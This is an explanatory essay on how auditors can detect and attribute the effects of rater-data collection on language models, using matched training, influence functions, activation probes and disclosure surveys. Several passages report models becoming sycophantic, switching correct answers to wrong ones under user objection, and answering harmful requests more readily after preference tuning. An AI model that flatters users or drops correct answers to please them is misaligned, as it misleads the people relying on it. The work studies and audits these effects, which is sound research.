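Language models poorly match the opinions of older Americans, and a shortage of older raters can't have created the problem. InstructGPT's workforce included almost nobody over 65, and the tuned models matched that age group badly, but so did the base models, before any rater had judged their answers. Hiring older raters might still improve the match.

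A lack of resemblance is equally hard to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite sides on an issue and always marked the supportive answer as preferred. Support for immigration rose by 53 percentage points with direct preference optimization but did not change with PPO, a common method that uses a separate reward model. An outsider who saw only the PPO model would see no sign that its feedback had always favored one side.

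A model's resemblance to a group is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the group's labels caused the model's behavior. Showing that requires changing who supplies the labels while keeping the rest of the training the same, as Ali and colleagues did, and an outsider can't do that with a finished commercial chatbot.

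## Detecting and auditing the effects of data collection

Detecting an effect of data collection and attributing it require different evidence. Auditors detect an effect by showing that models trained on data from two procedures differ by more than chance would explain. They attribute it by identifying the part of the procedure that caused it, such as the instructions or the choice of models that wrote the candidate answers. A developer, unlike an outsider, can plan a comparison between procedures before collecting any data.

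### During collection

The most valuable step is to assign workers at random to two or more versions of the instrument, as Kern and colleagues did with hate speech labels. Developers can only do this during collection, but it adds little cost because they can still train on all the labels. At least one version should go to two separate groups of workers, to show how much the labels vary when only the people change.

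Each worker should see the items in a different random order, with the candidate answers on random sides of the screen. Workers should judge some items again later, so that auditors can separate their stable preferences from momentary noise.

Eckman and colleagues recommend several other practices from survey research. Survey organizations often spend weeks or months testing their questions, partly through cognitive interviews, which check whether people understand the wording as intended, and then run a small pilot. Many also keep paradata, such as the time spent on each screen, the device used and mouse movements. If workers on one screen take two seconds to compare two long answers, they are probably satisficing, which would help explain why their labels differ.

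The number of workers needed depends on how much they differ. Detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent between two screens takes about 1,600 independent judgments per screen. Suppose each worker makes 50 judgments. If differences between workers account for 2 percent of the variance, the design effect is 1.98, and each screen needs about 3,200 judgments from 64 workers. If they account for 20 percent, the design effect is 10.8, and each screen needs about 17,300 judgments from almost 350 workers. A pilot can show whether the share is closer to 2 or 20 percent.

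### Before training

Auditors can first compare how often answers with a given feature win under each version of the screen. They can then estimate how much of the variance comes from workers. Chew and colleagues do this with mixed-effects models, which are regressions that give each worker and each item its own tendency. For a yes/no outcome, the share due to workers is

share = V_worker / (V_worker + V_item + V_round + π²/3)

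where each V is an estimated variance and π²/3, or about 3.29, is the variance that the model assigns to chance in a single choice. In Chew and colleagues' analysis of departures from the consensus, this gives 0.09/(0.09 + 0.55 + 0.05 + 3.29), or about 2 percent. For preference data, the outcome could be whether the worker chose the longer answer. The calculation runs on an ordinary computer but requires worker identifiers.

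Both checks cover only features that someone has thought to measure. Movva and colleagues' program proposes features from the answers themselves. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the raters' choices instead. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts with the judgments and searches for a short list of principles that would reproduce them:

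1. A language model reads each pair of answers along with the rater's choice and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. It votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as irrelevant.
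5. The program drops principles that rarely apply or don't help predict the choices, then ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

A language model then judges pairs using only the final list. The more of the raters' choices it reproduces, the better the list describes them.

Findeis and colleagues tested their method on AlpacaEval, a dataset of human judgments, after reversing every choice so that the data contradicted what language models usually prefer. They extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 66 percent of the reversed choices with the principles and 27 percent without them. The method can therefore recover preferences that the judging model does not share, but only if that model is capable enough. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing, even with the same principles.

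The researchers also searched for biases in about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. Raters in PRISM chose the answer that put neutrality ahead of information in 58.0 percent of the pairs where this principle applied, compared with 40.8 percent for visitors to Chatbot Arena. The gap is about seven standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the two datasets also differ in their participants, prompts and answers, and any of these differences could have caused the gap.

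Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles only correlate with the choices, and that different lists of principles may explain the same data equally well. Random assignment solves part of this problem. If auditors apply one fixed list to the labels from two randomly assigned screens, a clear difference between the two sets of results must come from the screens, even if the principles describe it poorly.

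Auditors can also try to predict what training will do. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They measured how activations differed between the answers in each preference pair and compared these differences with directions in activation space that represent values. This method required no training and predicted how the values of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model would change during preference tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Such predictions are accurate enough to help auditors decide which dispositions to test, but too rough to replace the tests.

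### Training matched models

The most direct test is to train the same model on data from each collection condition, holding the prompts, amount of data and training settings constant. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used this method to study an effect that reading the data would not have revealed. They measured how often a model answers a factual question correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, this rate rose from 12 to 32 percent during preference tuning.

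Nearly half of the tuning data came from a procedure called delta learning. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer, so the label depended only on which model had written the answer. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, which fell to 0.6 percent when the labels were reversed. The researchers then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writer models. The log of the ratio between the two writer models' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variance in the trained models' rates.

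These experiments show that the choice of writers caused the rise. It is less clear which trait of the writers mattered, because larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so pairs with a big gap in sycophancy often had a big gap in ability too. The study also covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used only one test of sycophancy.

### How many prompts and training runs

Most differences between labeling procedures are likely to be smaller. Suppose a model trained on labels from one screen hedges needlessly in 10 percent of its answers, and a model trained on labels from another screen does so in 13.5 percent. The number of prompts needed per model is

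n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.2068/0.001225, or about 1,320 prompts. By the same formula, 63 prompts would be enough to tell 12 from 32 percent. The prompts have to be independent. Ten answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so they count for less than answers to ten different prompts.

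This calculation compares two particular models. Training the same model again on the same labels, with a different random seed, will produce a slightly different rate. If τ is the standard deviation between training runs, the standard error of the gap between two conditions is

SE = √((2/R) × [τ² + p(1 − p)/n])

where R is the number of runs per condition, n is the number of prompts per run and p is the average rate. Suppose τ is 1.5 percentage points, an invented figure that a real audit would have to measure. With one run per condition and 1,320 prompts, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a gap of 3.5 points is only 1.4 standard errors. Unlimited prompts would reduce the standard error only to 2.1 points. Five runs per condition reduce it to 1.1 and restore the 80 percent chance of detection. The audit then requires ten training runs and 13,200 answers.

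Training with more seeds doesn't measure chance variation in the labels. Under the theory of tuning, with κ = 0.1, a difference of 0.034 in β between the screens would produce the gap between 10 and 13.5 percent. If each screen supplies 10,000 independent comparisons between equally good answers that differ in hedging, the standard error of that difference is about 0.028. Chance could therefore produce a gap almost as large, and every model trained on the same labels would tend to reproduce it. This is the main reason to give the same screen to two groups of workers. The gap between different screens has to be clearly larger than the gap between groups using the same screen before it can be attributed to the screens, and several pairs of groups would show ordinary variation better than one pair.

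Testing many traits also creates false alarms. An auditor who checks 40 traits at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about two apparent effects even if the screens make no difference. Dividing the threshold by 40 corrects for this but raises the number of prompts per model from 1,320 to about 2,800.

### Comparing rewards

If the developer uses reward models, auditors can check those before tuning a chatbot. They write pairs of answers that are as similar as possible except that one has the trait, then score both answers with the reward models from each condition:

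difference = average of [r_B(with) − r_B(without)] − average of [r_A(with) − r_A(without)]

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards learned from screens A and B. If the values being averaged have a standard deviation of 1 in log odds, about 196 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 0.2. Auditors have to put the rewards on a common scale. They also have to train more than one reward model per condition, because reward models vary between runs. OpenAI's goblin investigation made a similar comparison, but with answers the model had already produced.

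*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward that is easier to inspect because it assigns a visible weight to each behavior in a written rubric. The researchers fitted the weights to preferences from Google's Gemma model, which was following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The researchers could see and change this weight, and penalizing sycophancy reduced sensitivity to users' stated opinions. Auditors can inspect only the behaviors in the rubric, but the researchers argue that this kind of reward is also less able to learn biases that the rubric leaves out.

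### Removing data and retraining

When auditors find an unwanted trait without having planned a comparison, they can remove part of the data, retrain the model and see whether the trait weakens. They might remove one vendor's labels, one month's work or a set of suspicious examples.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigated why preference tuning made an OLMo 2 model more willing to answer harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers took prompts that the model refused before tuning but answered afterward, and averaged the difference in activations between the two responses to get a probe. They then calculated a similar difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe.

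Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retraining the model reduced harmful answers by 63 percent. Reversing the labels on those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78 percent but slightly worsened the model's mathematics. Removing the four worst of the 20 models that had written the answers in the pairs produced the largest reduction, 84 percent. As in the experiments by Blank and colleagues, the choice of these models was a large part of the cause of the harmful answers.

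Influence functions offer another way to rank examples. They estimate how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. The influence of example i is

influence = −g_valᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

where g_i describes how the model's error on example i changes as its parameters change, g_val describes the same for a trusted set of examples, and H adjusts for how sharply the error on the training data curves. A positive value means that more weight on the example would make the model worse on the trusted set. The choice of trusted set determines what the method looks for. If the better answer in that set is always short, high scores point to labels that teach the reward model to favor length.

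Min and colleagues tested this by changing labels in sets of 15,000 pairs so that about 6.6 percent favored a longer answer or about 4.2 percent favored a more sycophantic one. Influence scores were better than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods at identifying the altered labels. In the original data, people judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabeled. An auditor should have the same reviewers also check randomly chosen pairs, because people disagree with many ordinary preference labels.

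Storing the values of g_i was a major obstacle because they took up 160 megabytes per example. The researchers compressed them to 256 kilobytes, which cut the total for 15,000 examples from 2.4 terabytes to less than 4 gigabytes. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the trusted examples with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. It shows that some simple probes approximate this calculation more than 20 times faster. In one test, the paper used such a probe to select the safest 5 percent of a dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on that selection was as capable as one trained on all the data and scored much lower on a test for "evil" behavior.

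### When no examples are to blame

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven behaviors from an OLMo 3 model, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples for imitation learning with probes, other activation-based methods, influence estimates and an AI judge. For every behavior except refusal, removing the top-ranked 10 or 25 percent of examples generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training data did not reduce the number of answers that used it.

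The ranking methods did much better when the cause was known. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. Removing the highest-ranked half of the data cut this to 2.7 percent when ranked by a probe and to zero when ranked by the AI judge, while random removal cut it to 13.9 percent. A method that finds planted examples can therefore still fail on a trait that arose in ordinary training.

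One likely reason is that the model had already learned many of these habits as part of behaving like an assistant, so almost any chat training brought them out. Training only on coding problems produced most of the same behaviors. However, Rosser and Lee used a reduced training process with 1 percent of the original data, and full training might give different results.

Blank and colleagues had a similar failure when they used Goodfire's method to remove up to 60,000 pairs. The model remained as sycophantic as before. A random sample of 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect, which suggests that the cause was spread thinly across the dataset. Goodfire's method worked on harmful answers because many of the highest-ranked pairs directly rewarded a harmful answer over a refusal. For a trait without such obvious examples, auditors will probably learn more from changing a step of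 the procedure than from searching for individual labels.

### Reading a model's activations

Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of a trait by contrasting responses that do and don't show it. They can use the vector to monitor a model or screen training data, or add it during training so that the model doesn't have to develop the trait to fit the data.

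Auditors could measure how far two matched models have moved along the same vector, but they would need controls because any large disturbance might change a model's behavior. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used random directions and vectors made from examples with shuffled labels as controls. Both had almost no effect on the traits, while the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large.

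Auditors can examine activation differences without naming a trait in advance. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured models' activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, before and after fine-tuning. They translated the average differences into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what it had learned. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, these methods produced culinary words and recipes.

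An AI agent that received these results identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of 33 models, using at most five queries. Without the results, it succeeded for 39 percent, even with 50 queries. But ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data made the agent fail. Preference data usually cover many topics, so the effect of a labeling screen would probably be just as hard to detect. The method is better suited to checking a narrow dataset, such as one a contractor supplied on a single subject.

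The table compares what each method requires. The dollar figures come from Goodfire's analysis of 378,000 pairs and don't include retraining.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Answers and choices | Queries to a language model; Findeis and colleagues used the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini for the bias search |
| Matched training | Data from each condition, the starting model and the training settings | One training run per model |
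| Paired reward scores | Reward models from each condition | Scoring a few hundred pairs |
| Gradient-based influence estimates | Model weights and training examples | About $320 |
| Activation probe | Model weights before and after tuning, and training examples | About $30 once built |
| AI judge | Training examples | About $500 |
| Activation differences | Model weights before and after tuning | Processing 10,000 short texts and running an AI agent |

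### How attributions go wrong

A trait can disappear because the intervention damaged the model. After Rosser and Lee removed training examples chosen by a probe, one model referred much less often to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism. But it also scored like an untrained model on every other behavior, because the training run had gone badly. Auditors should therefore test several unrelated abilities and compare each removal with the removal of the same number of randomly chosen examples.

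A plausible reading of preference data can predict the opposite of what training does. Blank and colleagues had an AI judge look for agreement with the user in the OLMo 3 preference pairs. It found agreement in 5.9 percent of the preferred answers and 6.4 percent of the rejected ones. When only one answer endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was preferred 10.6 percent of the time. An auditor who relied on these figures would have expected tuning to make the model less sycophantic, but its rate of sycophancy more than doubled.

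Two parts of a procedure can also change together. Suppose a company hires a new vendor in the same week that it rewrites its instructions, and the next model hedges more. Removing the new vendor's labels may reduce the hedging even if the instructions caused it. To separate the two effects, the company would need workers from both vendors to label under both sets of instructions. Once auditors suspect one part of the procedure, the best way to confirm it is to change only that part, collect new labels from new workers and train again.

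A failed search is also hard to interpret, because the method may be too weak to find the trait. Auditors can check this by planting a trait and seeing whether the method detects it. If the method misses a planted trait of the size they care about, finding nothing in the real data is weak evidence that the trait is absent. It can still be weak evidence when the method detects the planted trait, as Rosser and Lee's experiments showed. Planted traits are also useful for testing remedies. Bhalla and colleagues used theirs to test whether methods such as changing the reward or filtering individual tokens returned the model to its original behavior.

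### What developers disclose

Outsiders can run most of these tests only on models whose developers publish far more than the finished model. Many of the studies above use OLMo because Ai2, the nonprofit that develops it, also releases the preference data, intermediate versions, training recipes and evaluations.

Large commercial developers publish much less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), covering models up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each release, such as how the company chose and trained annotators, what the annotators had to do and whether the company published the data. Each answer was graded from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information).

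Only GPT, Claude and Llama had detailed documentation, and only for early versions. Only InstructGPT's developers released their full labeling instructions. In an early paper, Anthropic included screenshots and excerpts from its instructions, described its workers' demographics and published about 160,000 comparisons. Meta reported collecting 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and explained how it screened the people who wrote example answers, but gave no demographics.

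Later documents give little or no information on these points. For GPT-4 and its successors, Chalkidis found no information about who the annotators were. The documentation for Claude 3 and Claude 4 lists typical tasks and states that Anthropic works with several data work platforms. The reports on Gemma mention only that human raters compared pairs of answers. The grades are one person's judgment, and the survey may have missed details that a company released elsewhere, but the decline is steep enough that it doesn't depend on the exact scores.

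Trade secrecy is one possible reason. Chalkidis puts more weight on three others: companies now write mainly about new abilities, their methods for collecting human feedback may have changed little, and AI-generated data have replaced much of the human data. AI-generated data still need documentation, because an AI judge also has instructions, a rating scale and an order in which it sees the answers.

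Current rules require only part of the information an auditor needs. Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from, how they obtained, selected and filtered the data, and how they looked for biases. It doesn't mention annotators or their instructions, although the Act's separate list for high-risk systems includes labeling procedures. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds a form with questions about the methods and resources used to annotate data. Regulators can request this documentation, but the public receives only a summary of the training content. None of these texts requires developers to compare two ways of collecting labels.

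### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Cost is the strongest practical objection. Ten training runs to study one change to a labeling screen would be hard to justify for a company's largest model. Developers can use a small model instead, as most experiments in this field do, but a larger model may react differently to the same labels. They could also run the cheaper checks every time and save matched training for major changes, such as a new vendor or rating scale. That plan can miss problems. In Blank and colleagues' study, a check of the labels would have missed the rise in sycophancy. Occasional matched training on procedures that look harmless would catch some of these cases.

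Worker privacy is a more serious concern for paradata than for ordinary labels. Eckman and colleagues note that collecting it may raise further privacy and ethical questions. A log of pauses and mouse movements could help an employer monitor people or cut their pay. But an audit rarely needs that much detail. The time per screen, rounded to the nearest few seconds and stored under a random code, is enough to identify ratings that were too fast to be careful. Developers can tell workers what they record, keep the records away from managers who decide on pay, and delete them after the analysis. Once the details are deleted, though, auditors can't test explanations that depend on them.

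Companies can also argue that their instructions and data give them a competitive advantage. This is a reasonable argument against publishing millions of comparisons, but a weaker one against publishing the number of annotators, how the company recruited them, or the difference in hedging between two versions of a screen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all released some details of this kind in 2022 and 2023, when they were already competing. For information that companies keep private, an outside reviewer could examine the full records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, who should therefore at least state how many workers, prompts and training runs the audit used and how large an effect it could have detected.
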